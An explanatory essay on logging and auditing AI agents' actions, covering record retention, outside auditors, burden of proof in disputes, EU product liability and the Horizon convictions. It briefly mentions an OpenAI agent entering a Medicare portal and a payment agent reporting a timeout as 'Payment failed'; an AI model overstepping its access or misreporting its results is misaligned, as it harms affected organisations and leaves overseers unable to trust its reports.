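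The incidents of 2026 show that a copy kept for 30 days would help little when an act is discovered late. Each delay in the table runs from the act until the developer recognised or documented it.

| Incident | Delay | Record kept 30 days | Record kept six months | Record kept one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | About 9 days | Available | Available | Available |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | Lost | Available | Available |
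| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | About three months | Lost | Available | Available |
| Anthropic's January incident | At least seven months | Lost | Lost | Available |

OpenAI and Anthropic found these incidents because they had kept their own records for longer. An ordinary customer might rely on the provider's copy as its second record of what an agent did. If the provider keeps that copy for only 30 days, the customer has to compare it with its own records every month, before it has any reason to suspect a problem.

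Keeping records for a year would have covered every case in the table, but cases that take longer to discover may not have come to light yet. Retention periods can differ by field. The earlier example company, with 50,000 runs a day, could store six years of short audit records in about 6.6 terabytes. It could keep full contents for a year, longer for payments and less for runs that only read public web pages. An investigator in the fifth year could still learn from the short records which version acted, what it did and on whose authority.

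How long the affected organisation keeps its own logs also matters. OpenAI notified Services Australia 83 days after its agent entered the Medicare portal. If the agency had deleted its server logs after 60 days, it would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of what the agent did there.

### What outside auditors may see

An auditor's conclusions depend on which records the company lets the auditor see. For example, those records determine whether the auditor can check the company's claim that a person approved every payment its AI agents made in March.

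| Access | What the auditor receives | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The company's own report | Whether the report is consistent with itself |
| Selected traces | Records that the company chose, perhaps redacted | Whether those payments had approvals |
| The auditor's own sample | A list of all payments, and any trace on request | Roughly how often approvals are missing, if the list is complete |
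| Raw records from several systems | All traces, the approvals log and the bank's log | Whether any payment lacked an approval |
| Staff and working systems | Interviews, and the ability to rerun the agent | Whether the people who approved payments understood what they were approving |

The largest improvement comes from having the auditor, not the company, choose the records. If 300 randomly chosen payments all have approvals, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1%, at 95% confidence, on the share of all payments without one. This bound doesn't apply if the company chooses the payments. In the Hugging Face investigation, the outsiders' random sampling exposed gaps in OpenAI's first selection of transcripts.

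Interviews can give auditors information that the records lack. A log may show that a manager approved 90 payments in three minutes, but only she can explain whether she had already reviewed them in a spreadsheet. Staff may also know of a system missing from the company's list. They can misremember, and their employer may be listening, so an auditor should compare what they say with the records.

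*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a formal scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" for developers of the most capable models. The levels run from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The scale would help readers interpret an auditor's approval, since "independently audited" can otherwise describe any row of the table above.

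Companies have serious objections to the deeper levels. Raw traces can contain working passwords, customers' secrets and methods of attack, and each additional reader gives thieves another person to target. An auditor who works for several competitors may carry ideas between them. Deep audits are also expensive, and there may be too few qualified people to do them. Auditors can reduce some of these risks by reading traces on the company's premises, searching them with software that returns only the necessary fields, and accepting limits on whom they work for next. These arrangements are reasonable as long as the auditor still chooses what to search for.

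Critics of voluntary audits have the opposite concern, that a company that selects and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one or not rehire a strict one. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 leaves this problem largely unsolved. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company's traces could support such an audit, but the accord is voluntary and gives the auditor no legal power to demand them.

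Under the Omnibus, AI Office officials will be able to order access to a system the Office supervises and an explanation of it, copy records, question staff and seal premises during an inspection. They can also appoint independent experts and auditors. If a company refuses to submit to an inspection or to answer a formal request for information, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. Companies keep some protection for business secrets, and authorities need a court's permission for an inspection where national law requires it.

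Inspectors may enter premises only in the European Union, so they may have to depend on what a provider sends them if its engineers and servers are elsewhere. The AI Office supervises a deployer only when the deployer, or a company in the same group, provides the system, so a bank that uses another company's agent remains under national authorities.

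## Who is held responsible when the record is missing or doubtful?

Courts have to decide disputes even when the records do not settle them. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is too weak. In most civil cases, the person making a claim has to show that it is more likely than not to be true. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A claimant or defendant may be unable to prove their case if the other side holds the records. Some laws therefore help the side without access to them, but in the British Post Office cases the law favoured the Post Office, which held the records.

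### A promised refund

Suppose a customer buys a sofa online for £640 and, 45 days later, asks the retailer's customer-service agent whether he can still return it. He says the agent promised him a full refund within 60 days. The retailer refuses to pay because its policy allows only 30. The retailer's log has a 20-minute gap at the time of the chat, and the model's provider deleted its copy after a month.

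A complete trace would have shown what the agent wrote. If it wrote "a colleague will check whether you qualify", the customer would probably lose. If it wrote "you have 60 days", the two sides would agree on the wording but could still argue about whether the agent's mistake binds the retailer. The trace might also show that the agent had read an out-of-date policy. That makes little difference to the customer, but it matters if the retailer wants the agent's developer to share the cost.

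A customer can win a claim over a chatbot's answer without the company's log of the conversation. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia relied largely on a screenshot of the chat. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. It told him he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline did not accept applications after travel. One of its employees had acknowledged that the chatbot's words were misleading. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him, but the tribunal held it responsible for all the information on its website and awarded him about CA$812, including interest and fees.

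The tribunal did not need to know which model the chatbot used or why it gave the wrong answer. It remarked that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of the chatbot and had relied on contract terms without supplying them. But neither side seriously disputed the chatbot's words, so the case is a poor guide to disputes about what an agent wrote.

### When the log has a gap

If the sofa customer took no screenshot, he has only his own account, though the retailer has nothing to contradict it. How far the gap itself supports him depends on its cause. Suppose his account and the retailer's denial are equally believable, so the odds that the agent made the promise are even. Suppose also that retailers lose 5% of the logs that would harm them and 1% of those that would help them. The loss then changes the odds as follows:

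new odds = 1 × (5% ÷ 1%) = 5 to 1, or about 83%.

If a server failure wiped every customer's chat for those 20 minutes, harmful and helpful logs were equally likely to disappear. The odds are therefore still even, and the customer loses because he has the burden of proof.

The dispute is too small for a US federal court, but Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure follows similar reasoning. It applies when a party loses electronic information that it should have kept for a current or expected lawsuit, because it did not take reasonable steps to keep it, and the information cannot be replaced from another source. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm, such as letting the customer present evidence about the loss. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information before presuming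 that it was unfavourable to that party, telling the jury to presume so, or deciding the case against that party.

Under this rule, the customer would get no help if a server failure destroyed the log before anyone expected a dispute. If the retailer carelessly deleted the log after receiving a letter from the customer's lawyer, the judge could order measures to repair the harm. If it deleted the log to defeat his claim, the judge could presume that the log contained the promise. The provider, which is not a party to the case, would normally face no consequences for routinely deleting its copy. But if the customer complained within the first month, the retailer should have asked the provider to save that copy.

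Rule 37(e) covers only information that a party recorded and then lost, so a retailer that has never logged its agent's chats cannot breach it by having no log.

### When two records disagree

Suppose the retailer recovers a log with no promise in it, and the customer produces a screenshot that shows one. Someone may have altered the log, the harness may have failed to record the reply, or the customer may have faked the screenshot. A tamper-evident log would make later alteration unlikely but would leave the other two explanations open. The court would look for other evidence, such as a return label that the retailer's system issued during the chat.

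Courts have begun to hear similar disputes over images and video. Blakes' *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026) describes a Canadian case, R. v. Flett, in which the accused claimed that videos showing them with a handgun were AI fakes. The court found that the accused had offered only a suspicion, and relied on testimony that the videos matched the accused's appearance at arrest. In Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield, a California court found that the plaintiffs had submitted AI-altered evidence and dismissed their case. It also suspected many other exhibits but lacked the time, money and expertise to investigate them.

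The US committee that drafts federal evidence rules has prepared a two-step test for disputes over whether generative AI fabricated an item of evidence. Under the draft, described in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the party alleging fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it occurred. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. A party could not trigger the test just by pointing out that log entries are easy to fake. The draft covers only fabrication by generative AI, so it would not apply if an employee had edited the log by hand. The committee is keeping the draft in reserve, partly because few judges have faced the problem.

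A separate proposal, Rule 707, covers evidence that is openly the product of AI. If a party offers such evidence without an expert witness and it amounts to an expert opinion, that party would have to show that the method was reliable. A log of what the agent wrote is probably not an opinion. But if the retailer had a model read 10,000 chats and conclude that the agent never promises late refunds, that conclusion would probably count as one. According to Furman, the latest draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system works, and judges would consider which records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can audit its output.

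Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee published a version for comment in August 2025 but decided in May 2026 not to advance it. That month, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that speakers at expert panels on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from ordinary uses of software. In November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

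Ontario may act sooner. Its civil rules committee has sent the province's attorney general a proposal to require parties to disclose the AI system, training methods and prompts behind AI-generated evidence, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

### Europe's rule for defective products

The European Union gives more help to people harmed by defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which still appears in many guides. Claimants must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. But they can ask for the manufacturer's records, and a refusal helps their case.

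Suppose an agent sold to households for organising files deletes a family's photographs. The claim could proceed in these steps.

1. The family presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, for example that the photographs disappeared minutes after the agent started.
2. The court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, such as the trace. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form.
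3. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
4. If the damage is typical of such a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it.
5. The developer can try to rebut both presumptions.

The phrase "at the defendant's disposal" weakens the presumption in step 3. Read literally, it means the presumption does not apply to a developer that never recorded a trace, because that developer has nothing to disclose. The family has two other routes. A court must presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of damage, and one of the directive's recitals gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging functions. A court must also presume that the product was defective, that the defect caused the damage, or both, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant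 shows that what is presumed is likely. An agent that leaves no trace would be a good candidate for this second route, but courts have not yet decided what counts as "excessively difficult".

The directive would not help the sofa customer, because it does not cover a lost refund. It covers injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that is not used for work. The customer can still sue under ordinary contract law. Only individuals, or people acting for them, can claim under the directive, so a business whose agent pays the wrong supplier also has to rely on other law.

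Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and many were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 countries had drafts, seven had taken only initial steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt their laws in the autumn. Private claimants generally cannot enforce a directive against a company until it is in national law, so some may have to rely on the older rules for a time. The new laws will also differ between countries. Finland and Sweden, for example, have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows that.

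### The Horizon convictions

In the Horizon cases, British courts presumed that a computer was right, and defendants could not get the records to show otherwise. Horizon, accounting software that the Post Office introduced in 1999, reported nonexistent shortfalls in branch accounts. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who ran the branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting, according to the Law Gazette.

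Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made computer evidence inadmissible unless the prosecution could show that the computer was working properly, so prosecutions could fail on technical requirements alone. Parliament repealed the section on the recommendation of the Law Commission, which advises on law reform. Since then, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains.

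Subpostmasters had almost no way to find evidence that Horizon was at fault. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that they lacked the IT expertise and forensic accounting skills to locate faults. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of known faults. Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, could also change branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Seema Misra's lawyers asked repeatedly for Horizon data before her trial in 2010 and did not get what they needed. She went to prison while pregnant, and the Court of Appeal did not quash her conviction until 2021. The Post Office had meanwhile spent more than £100 million trying to prevent subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

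The Ministry of Justice blames deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and argues that changing the presumption that computers work correctly would not have prevented them, according to BCS, a professional body for computing. The ministry is right that disclosure was essential, but the presumption made those failures easier because the prosecution did not have to examine Horizon before relying on it.

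The old rule, section 69, did not prevent every doubtful conviction either. In November 2026 the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which reviews possible miscarriages of justice, sent the Court of Appeal a third case based on Capture, the Post Office's earlier software. The Commission's *Third Post Office ‘Capture’ conviction referred by CCRC* dates the conviction to March 1998, when the rule was still in force.

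Reform has been slow. The government's call for evidence closed in April 2025. Baroness Chakrabarti then proposed an amendment to the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* that would restore section 69 and require prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable. According to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*, a minister said in February 2026 that work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion". Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) shows that the presumption was still in place on 10 March, when Lord Keen, speaking for the opposition, complained that the government had had long enough.

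Probable Futures, an academic research project, would put the burden of proof on the prosecution and set the level of scrutiny by type of system, with three tiers: complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated technologies, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. An agent based on a language model would presumably belong in the first tier.

An agent that works under an employee's login could cause a similar injustice. If money goes missing, the prosecution can produce a log with her name beside the transfer. To show that the agent made the transfer, she would need the agent's trace, which belongs to her employer.

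### Is a company safer without records?

Some managers may conclude that a full log mainly supplies evidence to people who sue the company, and they have reason to worry. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a lawsuit over a fatal explosion in Houston, in which an expert witness for the manufacturer 3M had to explain about 350 pages of his ChatGPT history, including the request "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury awarded $61.5 million and put 30% of the fault on 3M, though nobody can tell how much the chat history influenced the verdict.

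Leaving aside legal costs, a company saves money by having no logs if courts would then accept fewer claims than are true. Suppose 200 customers a year claim that the sofa retailer's agent promised them a £640 refund, and 80 of them (40%) are right. With complete logs, the retailer pays those 80 a total of £51,200. Without logs, it pays £76,800 if the courts accept 60% of the claims, but only £25,600 if they accept 20%.

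Whether a company gains from keeping honest records therefore depends heavily on the law. Presumptions against a party that withholds or destroys evidence increase what it can expect to pay when a log is missing, but they apply much less reliably to companies that never kept one. Many customers with good claims also never sue, which further reduces the expected cost of having no logs. For a company with no legal duty to keep logs, the objection can be correct as a matter of narrow self-interest. The best reply is that the same logs let the retailer find and stop false promises by its agent, which would reduce next year's claims. A company can also limit its exposure by deleting old records on a fixed schedule, as long as it stops deleting them when it expects a dispute.

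### Blame for the nearest employee

A detailed trace could also make it easier to blame whichever employee was closest to the harm. In the case of invoice 8841, the trace records the clerk's "Try again" with the time and her role, but it does not include the engineer who let the payment agent report a timeout as a failure. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control.

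Removing the clerk from the trace would not protect her, because her manager may remember that she answered. She needs the entry showing that the agent told her "Payment failed", because it makes her answer reasonable. A trace that included her instruction but not the agent's message would harm her most. The company should also read the trace alongside its change log and approvals, which can identify who released the faulty version and who accepted the risk. These records may not show who decided to give one clerk the questions from 200 agents, so an investigator also has to ask about workloads.

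Employees also need access to the records when their employer accuses them. The clerk could then find the misleading message herself, whereas the subpostmasters had no comparable way to investigate.

The Product Liability Directive gives people harmed by a product some protection against this shifting of blame, because a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when someone else's mistake contributed to the damage. If a defective medical agent drafts the wrong dose and a nurse approves it, the manufacturer cannot reduce the patient's compensation by blaming the nurse. The rule does not protect the nurse's job, which may depend on whether the trace includes what the agent showed her.
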